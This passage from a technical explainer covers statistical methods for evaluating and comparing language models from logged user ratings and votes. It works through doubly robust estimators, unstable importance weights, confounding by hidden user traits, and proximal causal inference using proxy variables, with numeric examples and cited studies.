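In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) study logs in which a model lists several answers in order and a person reorders them by preference. The model succeeds when its top answer is the person's favourite. Plain weighting needs the probability of the whole ordered list, and seven answers can come in 5,040 orders. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a person's preference depends on which answers are listed, not on their order, so they can use the probability of the set instead. This reduces the variance, and if the list always contains every possible answer, the weight is 1.

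In simulations with a correct reward model, a doubly robust estimator with set weights had the smallest error. When the reward model was wrong, the direct method had larger errors than the weighting methods, while the doubly robust versions were less affected.

The next test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven answers per prompt. Microsoft's Phi3 was the old model, and the new model was a mixture that moved step by step towards Meta's Llama3. Plain weighting did worst at every list length, and set weights did best for lists of three or more. The direct method did well for lists of two, but only because the best two answers were usually so close that a constant guess of 0.5 was nearly right. Phi3 and Llama3 only supplied probabilities for choosing among the seven existing answers. No users chose a model, so the test had no confounding to remove.

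*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses the weights to train a language model. Its data come from experiments that randomly assigned texts to readers and recorded a numerical response. Its method, causal preference optimization, adjusts the model to raise the weighted average response. The doubly robust version also uses predicted responses to newly generated texts.

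Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and used GPT-4 to compare the results on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On social media comments that annotators had labelled as hateful or not, the doubly robust version significantly beat a model trained on predicted responses alone. On texts about the Hong Kong protests, plain weighting beat that baseline and did better than the doubly robust version. Lin and colleagues suggest that responses to these texts were hard to predict, so the prediction term may have added noise. Small differences in these win rates are weak evidence, because GPT-4 agreed only slightly with individual human annotators (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the humans agreed with each other even less (0.17).

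Both kinds of model also appear in an estimator for pairwise votes by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. The old model writes two answers, m₁ and m₂, and z is 1 if a person prefers m₁ and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate how often the new model's answer would beat the old model's. Let ĝ(x, m, m′) be the predicted chance that m beats m′, and let ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ be its averages when fresh answers from the new model compete against m₁ and m₂. The three estimators average these quantities over all votes:

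- Direct method: ½ (ĝ₁ + ĝ₂)
- Weighting: ½ [w(m₁) z + w(m₂) (1 − z)]
- Doubly robust: ½ (ĝ₁ + ĝ₂) + ½ [w(m₁) − w(m₂)] [z − ĝ(x, m₁, m₂)]

The correction in the last line raises the estimate when the answer more typical of the new model wins more often than predicted. Xu and colleagues prove that the bias again depends on the product of the two models' errors.

An experiment on film reviews tested this, using a sentiment classifier in place of human voters so that the new model's true win rate, 68.1%, was known. The preference model was made wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the text probabilities were made wrong by taking them from a model without the right fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error fell sharply with more data as long as at least one of the two was right. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely improved beyond 800 votes.

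Xu and colleagues also trained models with this estimator. On summaries of Reddit posts, they compared their model with seven variants of direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on votes without a separate reward model. GPT-4o rated their model's summaries better in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. Their text probabilities for the old model were known to be inaccurate in this task, so the result supports the claim of robustness to a badly fitted model, but it doesn't test robustness to unrecorded traits.

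### Why weights on whole texts become unstable

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token. The weight w(m) is therefore also a product, and small differences compound. If the new model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old model, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If every probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 1/28,500. With weights this uneven, a few answers can determine the whole estimate.

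A rough calculation suggests that the information in weighted ratings shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio for each token is independent of the others and roughly normal, with standard deviation s. Then n weighted ratings of T-token answers carry about as much information as n × e^(−Ts²) unweighted ones. With s = 0.1, a thousand weighted ratings are equivalent to about 135 unweighted ones if the answers are 200 tokens long, and to less than one if they are 1,000 tokens long.

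Overlap can also fail completely. A model that always picks the most likely next token gives one text a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0, so its log has no information about any other answer a new model might write.

The doubly robust estimator eases the problem because the weights multiply only the prediction errors, but a weight of 17,000 can make even a small error dominate the estimate. Xu and colleagues assume in their proofs that the weights have an upper limit, and in training they clip them, replacing very large weights with a maximum value. Lin and colleagues had to stabilize their estimated rewards to keep them within the range a computer can represent. Bhargava and colleagues avoid the most extreme weights by considering only a short list of answers.

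Clipping the weights reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. In the example with strict and lenient users, capping the weights at 2 gives an estimate of (320 × 1.25 + 40 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.48 for A and 0.43 for B, so A, the worse model, again has the higher estimate, even though the analyst knows who is strict.

An analyst can compare two models that are both in the log without using text probabilities. The weight then depends on the chance that a user picks the model, which doesn't shrink as answers get longer.

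### Comparing models that are already in the log

The basic formulas apply directly to routing. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router from logs that record only one model's result for each query. They use the doubly robust formula to estimate what the other models would have scored, then train the router to minimize regret, the average loss from sending a query to a model other than the best one.

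Tsiourvas and colleagues' larger benchmark, SPROUT, has 44,241 prompts and the results of 13 models on each prompt. To imitate a log, they kept one model's result per prompt and discarded the rest. The table shows the resulting routers' average scores over ten trials, where the score is accuracy minus a penalty for cost.

| How the router learned | No cost penalty | Cost penalty λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
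| One result per prompt, no adjustment | 66.9 | 54.1 |
| Direct method | 83.3 | 63.2 |
| Doubly robust estimates, then regression | 83.5 | 63.6 |
| Doubly robust estimates, then regret training | 85.0 | 65.5 |
| All models' results known | 86.0 | 67.0 |

Adjustment matters here, but the direct method achieves most of the gain. With no cost penalty, doubly robust estimates add only 0.2 points to the direct method when both choose the model with the highest predicted score, which is less than the spread reported for either method (0.3 points each). Training on regret adds another 1.4 points, but through a better training objective rather than better removal of bias.

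Tsiourvas and colleagues assume that the recorded query fully explains the choice of model. Their simulation departs from this a little, because it picked each model with a probability proportional to e^accuracy, using the model's actual accuracy on that prompt. The router received only a numerical summary of the prompt, which can't predict accuracy perfectly. If all 13 models were right on half of the prompts, independently of one another, each would look right on about 72% of its logged prompts. But this would raise every model's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The good results are therefore little evidence of how the method would handle a trait that favours one model over another.

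For votes between logged models, the pair takes the place of the single model. Let μ̂(x) be the predicted chance that model j beats model k on prompt x, and π̂(x) the estimated chance that the log contains a vote on this pair. With S = 1 if there is such a vote and Y = 1 if j won it, the doubly robust estimate of j's win rate against k is the average over prompts of

μ̂(x) + S (Y − μ̂(x)) / π̂(x).

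In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) extend this from single pairs to whole rankings. For Borda scores, they average these estimates over a model's opponents. For other scores, such as Bradley-Terry strengths, they also multiply each pair's correction by how sensitive the score is to that pair's win rate.

The main benefit of the doubly robust method is more reliable confidence intervals. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, its 95% intervals contained the true Borda scores in 94% of runs, compared with only 17% for the direct method. For Bradley-Terry strengths, the figures were 90% and 9%. The direct method's intervals were far too narrow because they did not account for errors in the fitted predictions. An automated judge's opinion can also be an input to those predictions, and in the simulations better judges reduced the error.

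In the same study, Frauen and colleagues also ranked 20 models using Chatbot Arena votes on 32,980 prompts. The direct and doubly robust scores were similar, but the direct method's intervals had almost no width. These votes came from randomly drawn pairs, so there was little confounding by user traits to correct. Frauen and colleagues warn that debiasing cannot remove the bias that arises when votes are missing for unrecorded reasons, and that the weights become unstable when some pairs, prompts or groups of annotators are rare in the data.

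### The error that remains when the trait is missing

Now suppose the log doesn't record strictness, as is usually the case. The analyst can still fit the log perfectly. Users of A are satisfied 72% of the time, and half of all users choose A, so the best available rating model predicts 0.72 for everyone and the best available choice model gives everyone a propensity of 0.5. All three estimators then return 0.72, as shown in the last row of the first table.

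More generally, with good models and enough data, all three converge to the average of E[Y | x, a] over the population's recorded variables x. For people with the same x, this differs from the true value by

Σ E[Y | a, x, u] × (P(u | x, a) − P(u | x)), summed over the values u of the hidden trait.

The term in brackets is the extent to which a kind of user is over-represented among those who chose a. In the running example, which has no recorded variables, the errors are

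for A: 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.12

for B: 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = −0.12

Together they turn B's true lead of 0.10 into a deficit of 0.14.

The error is zero if the trait doesn't affect ratings, or if it doesn't affect choices once x is known. Adding variables to x helps if they explain the link between the trait and the choice. A more flexible machine learning model doesn't help, because it can only estimate E[Y | x, a] more accurately, and that is the wrong quantity. Jin and Syrgkanis similarly describe a reward model trained only on self-selected ratings as having low variance but inheriting the bias from model choice.

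Double robustness requires either the rating model or the choice model to be correct, which means accounting for everything that links choice and rating, including the hidden user traits U. Both models can fit the log perfectly and still omit U. Double robustness therefore can't correct for the missing variable, although it does protect against a poor fit in one of the two models.

Votes are vulnerable in the same way when users choose which models to compare, because comparing two models cancels out a voter's strictness but not their taste. Suppose half of users like concise answers and prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, while the other half prefer A 30% of the time. A's true win rate is 50%. If users who like concise answers make up 80% of those who choose to compare the two models, A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the votes.

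Knowing the exact text probabilities doesn't help either. A developer can calculate how likely its own model was to write a certain answer, but that probability doesn't explain why the user was talking to that model. If concise answers come mostly from a model whose users like concise prose, the ratings of those answers reflect those users' taste. Reweighting the ratings by text probabilities would then include that taste in the estimated rating of any new model that writes concisely.

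### Why the usual checks don't reveal it

*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows the failure in a simulated recommender system with two items. One item satisfies 70% of all users. The other satisfies everyone in a niche group and nobody else. The system usually shows each user the item that suits them better, but with probability ε it shows the other one. The analyst sees which item each user was shown and how they responded, but not who belongs to the niche.

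If the niche is 20% of the population, showing everyone the niche item would satisfy only 20% of people, so the general item is far better. With ε = 0.05, however, most people who saw the niche item belong to the niche. Its estimated value is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83,

which beats the general item's 0.70. The estimate favours the niche item whenever the system makes mistakes less than about 10% of the time. A system that is better at matching people to items thus produces a more misleading log. In the published simulation, two million samples per setting didn't help. Weighting with the true propensities, which depend on group membership, picked the right item, while weighting with estimated propensities often picked the wrong one. The simulation is about recommendations, but a specialist coding assistant that only specialists use would pose the same problem.

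Two standard checks on the weights can fail to detect a missing confounder. One compares how often each action appears in the log with how often the propensities imply it should, and the other tests whether the average weight is 1. Propensities estimated from the log's own frequencies pass the first check by construction, and Jeunen and London prove that they pass the second even when a confounder is missing. In the running example, weights that ignore strictness are 2 for the 500 users of A and 0 for the other 500, so they average 1. Weights that account for strictness are 1.25 for 400 of A's users, 5 for the other 100 and 0 for everyone else, so they also average 1. The second check therefore can't distinguish the biased estimate of 0.72 from the correct 0.60. Self-normalized weighting, which divides by the sum of the weights, has the same bias.

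The true propensities would solve the problem even if nobody recorded the trait. If a router picks models partly at random and stores the probability it used each time, the analyst can use those probabilities as ê without knowing what went into them. In the running example, storing 0.8 or 0.2 with each rating would be enough. When people choose their own assistants, nobody records these probabilities, and the analyst can't recover them from the choices alone.

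The confounding test by Lin and colleagues shows how much the estimates depend on a known assignment. In their Hong Kong experiment, readers said on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. To imitate extreme confounding, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every response, so that 60 became −60, and trained the prediction model on the reversed responses. The weighting term still used the original randomized data. For each method, they then used 600 pairs of texts to compare language models trained with and without the corrupted predictions. The method that relied on predictions alone became significantly worse. Plain weighting didn't change because it uses no predictions. The doubly robust method improved slightly, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why.

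Reversing every response is a harsh test of a bad prediction model, but it doesn't realistically represent self-selection, because no hidden trait decided who read what. The doubly robust method's theoretical guarantee also requires the exact probability with which the experiment assigned each text. Lin and colleagues estimated that probability with a language model, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their result. In a log without randomized data, the remaining option is a prediction model that gets cause and effect right. Lin and colleagues note that this would require data on all the confounders, and that analysts of text rarely know what all of them are.

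## When can proxies stand in for a hidden user trait?

Adjusting for a single proxy for strictness, such as a user's past ratings of other apps, usually removes only part of the bias. Using two proxies that meet certain conditions can remove all of it, even if their accuracy is unknown.

### One noisy proxy

Suppose the log of 500 lenient and 500 strict users contains a label W, which reads "strict" or "lenient" and matches the user's true type 80% of the time. Its errors are random, so among users of the same type, the label has nothing to do with which model they chose or how they rated it. It splits the log like this:

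| | Users of A | Satisfied with A | Users of B | Satisfied with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = strict | 160 | 96 (0.600) | 340 | 178 (0.524) |
| W = lenient | 340 | 264 (0.776) | 160 | 112 (0.700) |

An analyst who treats W as the trait weights both rows equally, because half of all users have each label. This gives estimates of 0.688 for A and 0.612 for B. A's lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.076, but A still ranks first even though B is actually better by 0.10.

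The bias remains because B's users are stricter than A's even among users with the same label. Among those labelled strict, half of A's users are actually strict, compared with 94% of B's. Among those labelled lenient, the shares are 6% and 50%. The label would have to be right about 91.5% of the time for this adjustment to rank B first.

The adjustment did at least move the comparison in the right direction. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, prove that the adjusted difference lies between the raw difference and the true one if the trait and the proxy each have two values, the proxy's errors don't depend on choice or rating, and the trait pushes ratings the same way for both models. Strictness meets the last condition because strict users rate both A and B lower. Under the same conditions, a more accurate proxy leaves less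 bias, as long as it classifies each type of user correctly at least half the time.

Taste can easily break the condition. In the earlier example of users with a favourite model, both models average 0.82 in the log, but their true average is 0.70. Suppose a label identifies every fan of A but also mislabels a quarter of B's fans as fans of A. Adjusting for this label gives 0.735 for A and 0.775 for B. Both estimates are closer to 0.70 than the raw averages were, but the comparison is worse, because the raw averages were correctly tied and the adjusted estimates put B ahead by 0.04.

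The condition is unnecessary if the question is only about one model's current users. In the same example, moving A's users to B would lower their average satisfaction by 0.24. The raw difference between the models is 0 and the adjusted difference is 0.09, so adjusting brings the estimate closer to the true value. Ogburn and VanderWeele prove that, for this question, the adjusted difference always lies between the raw and true differences.

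An analyst can check the condition on the proxy. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that if the condition holds for the proxy, it also holds for the hidden trait, which Ogburn and VanderWeele had thought was not guaranteed. In the strictness example, users labelled strict rate both models lower, so the check passes. In the example with favourites, users labelled as fans of A rate A higher and B lower, so it fails.

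Peña also drew 10,000 random versions of the problem. Only half met the condition, but in 94% the adjusted difference lay between the raw and true differences. In those cases it was usually closer to the raw one, as in the strictness example, where adjustment removes only about a quarter of the bias. Peña warns that real populations may not resemble random draws. Adjustment is also less reliable for traits with more than two values. Ogburn and VanderWeele cite earlier work in which adjusting for a mislabelled trait of this kind increased the bias or reversed its direction.

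### Correcting for known error rates

If the analyst knows how often W is wrong, simple algebra removes the rest of the bias. Let ε be the chance that a strict user gets the label "lenient", and δ the chance that a lenient user gets the label "strict". In any group of users with the same model and the same rating, the number labelled strict is then (1 − ε) times the truly strict users plus δ times the truly lenient ones. The number labelled lenient gives a second equation. Solving the two gives

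truly strict users = [(1 − δ) × (number labelled strict) − δ × (number labelled lenient)] / (1 − ε − δ).

For A's users, this is (0.8 × 160 − 0.2 × 340) / 0.6 = 100. The same formula applied to A's satisfied users gives (0.8 × 96 − 0.2 × 264) / 0.6 = 40. So 40 of A's 100 strict users are satisfied, and 40% is the correct rate. Repeating the calculation for the other groups recovers the full table of strict and lenient users, which gives the true averages of 0.60 and 0.70. The analyst still can't tell which individuals are strict, but needs only the totals to compute the averages.

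Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, calls this approach effect restoration and extends it to traits with many values by inverting a matrix of error rates instead of dividing by a single number. Dividing by 1 − ε − δ magnifies random error. If ε and δ add up to 1, the label carries no information about the trait and the formula divides by zero.

The larger danger is assuming the wrong error rate for W. If the analyst assumes that W is wrong 10% of the time when the true rate is 20%, the corrected averages are 0.666 for A and 0.634 for B. A still leads, and more data would not correct this. If the assumed rate were 30%, the analyst would notice the mistake because the corrected count of satisfied strict users of A would be −30, but a rate of 10% gives only possible counts.

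The same log and the same label fit a population in which B is better by 0.10 and another in which A is better by 0.03, so one proxy with an unknown error rate isn't enough to determine even which model is better. *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) shows the same for a simple linear model with normally distributed variables, even when the distribution of the hidden trait is known.

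Pearl suggests learning the error rates by measuring the trait properly in a sample of users. For example, a company could ask a few hundred users to rate a fixed set of answers and compare the results with W. Oktay, Atrey and Jensen learn the error model from a second data set, which works only if the label has the same error rates in both data sets.

*Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference* (Kuroki and Pearl, 2014) gives conditions under which the correction works without an external study. With two proxies whose errors are unrelated, the analyst can sometimes work out the error rates from the log. This requires W to be linked to the rating only through the trait. Past ratings of other apps might not meet this requirement, for example if some people rate everything at the top of the scale regardless of how satisfied they are.

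### Solving the example with two proxies

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, found that the error rates are unnecessary. Suppose the log contains a second label Z, which also matches strictness 80% of the time and whose errors have nothing to do with those of W. The analyst sorts users by model and by Z, then records two averages in each group:

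| Group | Users | Share with W = strict | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Z = strict | 160 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| A, Z = lenient | 340 | 0.235 | 0.776 |
| B, Z = strict | 340 | 0.765 | 0.524 |
| B, Z = lenient | 160 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

W measures how strict each group is. Its error rates are the same in every group, so two groups with the same share of W = strict must contain the same share of truly strict users. This share is 0.500 among A's users labelled strict by Z, among B's users labelled lenient by Z, and in the whole population. The average ratings in those two groups are therefore the averages each model would get from the whole population: 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B.

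This shortcut works because the example is symmetrical. Usually no group matches the population, so the analyst has to work out how the average rating changes with the share of W = strict. The *outcome bridge function*, h(W, a), describes this relationship. It assigns a number to each value of W so that, in every group, the average of these numbers equals the average rating.

Write h(1) for users whom W labels strict and h(0) for those it labels lenient. For model A, the two groups give

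0.600 = 0.500 h(1) + 0.500 h(0)

0.776 = 0.235 h(1) + 0.765 h(0)

and the solution, before rounding, is h(1) = 0.267 and h(0) = 0.933. For model B,

0.524 = 0.765 h(1) + 0.235 h(0)

0.700 = 0.500 h(1) + 0.500 h(0)

so h(1) = 0.367 and h(0) = 1.033. W labels half of the population strict, so the average of h over everybody is 0.5 × 0.267 + 0.5 × 0.933 = 0.60 for A and 0.5 × 0.367 + 0.5 × 1.033 = 0.70 for B. These are the true model values, and no step used the 80%.

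The value 1.033 is possible because only the average of h over users of the same type has to be a satisfaction rate. Lenient users get the label "strict" 20% of the time, so their average with model B is 0.2 × 0.367 + 0.8 × 1.033 = 0.90. For strict users it is 0.50. Both are the correct satisfaction rates. The values of h have to be further apart than these rates because W sometimes mislabels users. Strict users are only 60 percentage points more likely than lenient ones to get the label "strict", so a difference of 0.4 in satisfaction rates requires a difference of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 in h.

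### What the two proxies must satisfy

The two proxies have different roles, so they must meet different conditions. For example, *Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference* (Ringlein, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of side effects after a new vaccine, where the hidden trait was how readily people seek medical care. The study used visits for ringworm as Z and visits for injuries as W. People who seek care readily make more of both kinds of visit, but neither ringworm nor injuries should otherwise have much to do with the vaccine.

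For a chat user, Z could be whether they read a published comparison of the models before choosing one, and W could be their average rating of other apps up to that point. Strict users may be more likely to read comparisons and to rate apps low. The method requires the following, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and a vertical bar means "given".

- *The hidden trait accounts for the remaining confounding*: Y(a) ⊥ A | U, X. This is the earlier no-confounding condition, applied to users who share the same trait and the same recorded variables X. If expertise also affects both choice and rating, U has to include expertise as well as strictness.
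- *Overlap holds for the hidden trait*: P(a | u, x) > 0. Some strict users and some lenient users must choose each model.
- *Z has no separate link with the rating*: Z ⊥ Y | U, A, X. Among equally strict users of the same model, those who read the comparison must give the same ratings on average as those who didn't. This fails if the article raised their expectations or taught them to write better prompts.
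- *W has no separate link with the choice or with Z*: W ⊥ (A, Z) | U, X. Among equally strict users, app ratings must not vary with the chosen model or with having read the comparison. This fails if one of the apps comes from B's developer and fans of the brand rate it highly.

The conditions allow Z to influence the choice of model, so it doesn't matter if the comparison persuaded people to pick B. They also allow W to be related to the rating for reasons other than strictness, so a habit of using the top of the scale is harmless if it is unrelated to model choice and Z.

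With recorded variables included, the bridge equation is

E[Y | a, z, x] = E[h(W, a, x) | a, z, x],

and the result is

E[Y(a)] = E[h(W, a, X)],

where the last average runs over everyone in the log, whichever model they used.

The proof, which Shpitser, Wood-Doughty and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) set out in *The Proximal ID Algorithm*, needs only a few steps. Take the users of model a with Z = z. Given the trait, Z adds nothing about the rating or about W, so both sides of the bridge equation are averages over the same mix of user types:

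Σ_u E[Y | a, u, x] P(u | a, z, x) = Σ_u E[h(W, a, x) | u, x] P(u | a, z, x).

Let g(u) be the average difference between the rating and the bridge for users of type u. The equation requires g to average zero in every group defined by Z. In the example, A's two groups contain 50% and 6% strict users, so g can average zero in both only if g(1) and g(0) are both zero. The bridge is therefore correct on average for each type, even though the log doesn't record types. Since W doesn't depend on the chosen model once the type is known, averaging h over the whole population weights each type by its share of that population.

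### Completeness and the number of user types

We need *completeness* to conclude that a function that averages zero in every group is zero for every user type. Completeness means that if E[g(U) | z, a, x] = 0 for every z, then g(U) must be zero. This requires different values of Z to go with sufficiently different mixes of users.

When the trait has a limited number of values, completeness requires the rows of a matrix to be linearly independent. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (Schott, 2026) states this condition for the matrix with entries P(u | z, a, x), which has one row per user type and one column per value of Z. Z therefore needs at least as many values as there are user types. If users were strict, lenient or indifferent, a yes-or-no Z would provide only two equations for three unknown differences, one per type, and a bridge could satisfy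 both equations while being wrong for all three types.

W must be rich enough too, or a suitable bridge may not exist. If W has only two values, h can take only two values per model, which generally can't reproduce three different satisfaction rates.

Miao and colleagues give a condition that an analyst can check. If U, W and Z each have k values, the matrix of probabilities P(w | z, a) must be invertible for each model a. For two-valued proxies, this means that W and Z must correlate among A's users and among B's users. In the example, the share of W = strict differs by 0.265 between the two Z groups for both models. However, the check assumes the right k, and an analyst can't tell from the log how many types of user there are. Ringlein and colleagues therefore advise analysts to decide specifically what U is before judging the proxies. A very broad U makes it easier to believe that nothing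 else confounds the comparison, but harder to believe that Z and W vary with all of it.

Having more proxy values than user types does no harm in principle. The bridge equation may then have many solutions, but they all give the same model value. For continuous traits and proxies, the equation is harder to solve, although completeness holds in many common statistical families, including the normal distribution when the proxies are correlated. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated averages can lead to large errors in h, so practical methods restrict h to fairly simple or smooth functions.

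Testing whether the models differ for any type of user takes less information than estimating the size of the difference. If the models didn't differ, two groups with the same mix of users would give the same average rating whichever model they used. In the table above, two groups have the same share of W = strict but average ratings of 0.60 and 0.70, so the models must differ. Miao and colleagues turn this into a formal test, which requires a W with as many values as there are user types, and more combinations of model and Z than user types. Two models and a two-valued Z make four combinations, which is enough to test for a difference with three types of user, even though that Z has too few values to estimate its size.

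### Finding proxies in a chat log

Time order can rule out some of the forbidden links. A rating given before the user first tried either model can't result from the choice between them. This makes earlier ratings natural candidates for W, but they must still not directly affect the choice. If a bad experience with A last year lowered the user's average rating and also led the user to choose B, the condition on W fails.

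Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues point out that Z can even be measured after the outcome. In a study of air pollution and hospital admissions, tomorrow's pollution can serve as Z, because it can't cause today's admissions and admissions don't cause pollution. In a chat log, however, the model a user picks next month would be a poor choice for Z, because an unsatisfying answer today gives the user a good reason to switch.

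A user's other choices might also serve as proxies. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) notes that when the same hidden trait drives many choices, each of the others can serve as the proxy that is independent of the choice of interest, given the trait. A user's choice of search engine or code editor could then be W. The independence would fail if the products were bundled, for example if the editor came with one of the models already installed.

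A company could also create proxies by asking new users to rate two sets of sample answers, without model names, before they choose a model. Everyone would see the same samples, and each user's average rating would be Z for one set and W for the other. Ringlein and colleagues call such measures *disconnected proxies* because they are linked to the choice and the outcome only through the trait. Each can serve as either Z or W. The main remaining worry is that the two measures share an error. A user in a bad mood may mark both sets down, so collecting the ratings on different days would be safer. The samples also have to bring out the relevant trait. Ratings of travel tips may show how strict someone is, but not whether that person likes terse code.

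Proxies are easy to confuse with instrumental variables, which influence the choice of model but are independent of the hidden trait. A proxy must be related to the trait. If an employer sets each person's default model by lottery, the lottery result is an instrument and contains no information about who is strict. Among people who ended up with the same model, the result may still be related to strictness, because those who overrode the default can differ from those who accepted it. Ringlein and colleagues say that the practical consequences of using an instrument as Z are largely unexplored.

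The prompt might reveal a lot about the user, but it also affects the answer and therefore the rating, so text is a difficult source of proxies.

### Weights from the treatment bridge

The outcome bridge takes the place of the rating model in the direct method. A second function, the *treatment bridge* q(Z, a, x), takes the place of the weights in inverse propensity weighting. It solves

E[q(Z, a, x) | w, a, x] = 1 / P(a | w, x),

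and the model value is then

E[Y(a)] = E[1{A = a} Y q(Z, a, X)].

The two proxies swap parts here, so completeness now requires W to vary enough with the hidden trait.

In the example, 32% of the users with W = strict chose A, and so did 68% of those with W = lenient. The right-hand sides are therefore 3.125 and 1.471, and the equations for A are

3.125 = 0.500 q(1) + 0.500 q(0)

1.471 = 0.235 q(1) + 0.765 q(0)

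with the solution q(1) = 6.25 and q(0) = 0. Only A's users labelled strict by Z count, and 96 of those 160 are satisfied, so the estimate is 96 × 6.25 / 1,000 = 0.60. These weights look crude, but they are right on average. A's strict users have Z = strict 80% of the time, so their average weight is 5. A's lenient users have it 20% of the time, so theirs is 1.25. These are the weights an analyst would have used if strictness had been in the log.

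The two bridges can be combined in the same way as the two ordinary models. The doubly robust proximal estimator is the average over all users of

h(W, a, X) + 1{A = a} q(Z, a, X) (Y − h(W, a, X)),

and it converges to the right value if either bridge is correct. Suppose the analyst gets the outcome bridge for A badly wrong and uses 0.72 for everyone. The correction is (96 − 0.72 × 160) × 6.25 / 1,000 = −0.12, which brings the estimate back to 0.60. If the outcome bridge is right and the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero in each group defined by Z.

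In *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls*, Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2021) attribute the approach to Cui and colleagues. They say it can reach the best possible precision in large samples, but that its original version needed parametric formulas for the bridges and a unique solution for each. Like the ordinary doubly robust estimator, the approach protects only against a poor fit. Both bridges rely on the same independence conditions, so a Z that affects ratings directly can bias both.

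Even valid proxies give a less precise estimate than the trait itself would. With 1,000 ratings in this example, a 95% confidence interval for B's lead would run from roughly −0.01 to 0.21 with proxies, compared with about 0.04 to 0.16 if the log recorded strictness. Matching that precision with proxies therefore takes about three times as many ratings, and more if the proxies are less than 80% accurate.

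### Estimating the bridges from data

Ordinary regression doesn't find the outcome bridge, because the bridge has to match the ratings within groups defined by Z, and regressing A's ratings on W matches them within groups defined by W. The regression gives the average rating for each label, 0.600 and 0.776, and averaging those over the population gives the biased 0.688 again.

For simple cases, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues propose a two-stage regression. The analyst first predicts W from the model, Z and the recorded variables, then regresses the rating on the model, the predicted W and the recorded variables. In the example, the second regression gives B an advantage of exactly 0.10. Standard instrumental-variables software can run both stages, with W as the variable to be predicted and Z as the instrument. The basic version assumes that the trait shifts the ratings of both models equally,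 which holds for strictness in the example but not for taste. In the example with favourite models, the regression also needs a term that lets the effect of W differ between A and B.

Kallus and colleagues developed a more flexible method, *minimax estimation*, which uses two functions to find h. One is a candidate bridge. The other, the critic, identifies groups of users, defined by Z, the model and the recorded variables, in which the candidate's average differs from the average rating. The method picks the candidate whose largest discrepancy is smallest. For example, suppose the candidate is the ordinary regression of A's ratings on W. For A's users with Z = strict, it predicts an average of 0.688, but the actual average is 0.600, and a critic can detect this difference. The correct bridge has no such discrepancy in any group. Both functions can be neural networks, so the analyst doesn't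 have to know the shape of the bridge in advance.

Kallus and colleagues also replace completeness with the requirement that an outcome bridge and a treatment bridge both exist and are correct for every value of the hidden trait. The log then determines the model value. When the trait and proxies take a limited number of values, this requirement is weaker than completeness. To estimate A's value, for example, the analyst doesn't need to distinguish two types of user who rate A the same and choose it equally often. The estimated model value can converge to the truth even if the estimated bridge doesn't converge to a particular function, because many bridges may give the same average.

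### Conversations with several turns

The discussion so far covers one model choice and one rating. In a longer conversation, the user may switch models partway through, perhaps because of a hidden reaction to earlier answers, such as growing impatience. That reaction can also affect the final rating.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues extend the method to repeated choices by working backwards. Take two turns with models a₀ and a₁, and proxies Z₀, W₀, Z₁ and W₁, measured before the choice at each turn. The first bridge, h₁, uses both W's to match the final rating:

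E[Y | a₀, a₁, z₀, z₁] = E[h₁(W₀, W₁, a₀, a₁) | a₀, a₁, z₀, z₁].

The second bridge, h₀, treats the first as its outcome and uses only what was available at the start:

E[h₁(W₀, W₁, a₀, a₁) | a₀, z₀] = E[h₀(W₀, a₀, a₁) | a₀, z₀].

The average of h₀ over all users is the average rating if everyone used a₀ and then a₁. With more turns, the analyst adds one bridge per turn. If the bridges are linear, the analyst can estimate them with a series of ordinary regressions.

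The independence conditions now apply at every turn. The second-turn proxy W₁ may depend on the first model, since a poor first answer can make anyone impatient. But given the hidden traits and the history so far, it must not depend on the second choice of model. Completeness is also harder to satisfy because it applies to the whole history of the trait. If a user can be patient or impatient at each turn, there are four possible histories after two turns and 1,024 after ten, and the recorded Z's have to distinguish them all. A stable trait such as strictness is easier because each turn measures it again without adding a new unknown.

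## Can text and learned representations serve as proxies?

What users write is usually the richest information about them in a chat log. Their vocabulary may show expertise, and their complaints about earlier answers may show strictness. To use text in a statistical model, analysts usually turn it into a *learned representation*, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that a trained model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers.

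An analyst can use text or its representation in three ways, each with its own assumption:

- *As a substitute for the trait.* The analyst adjusts for the representation as if it were the trait. This requires the text to reveal everything about the user that affects both choice and rating.
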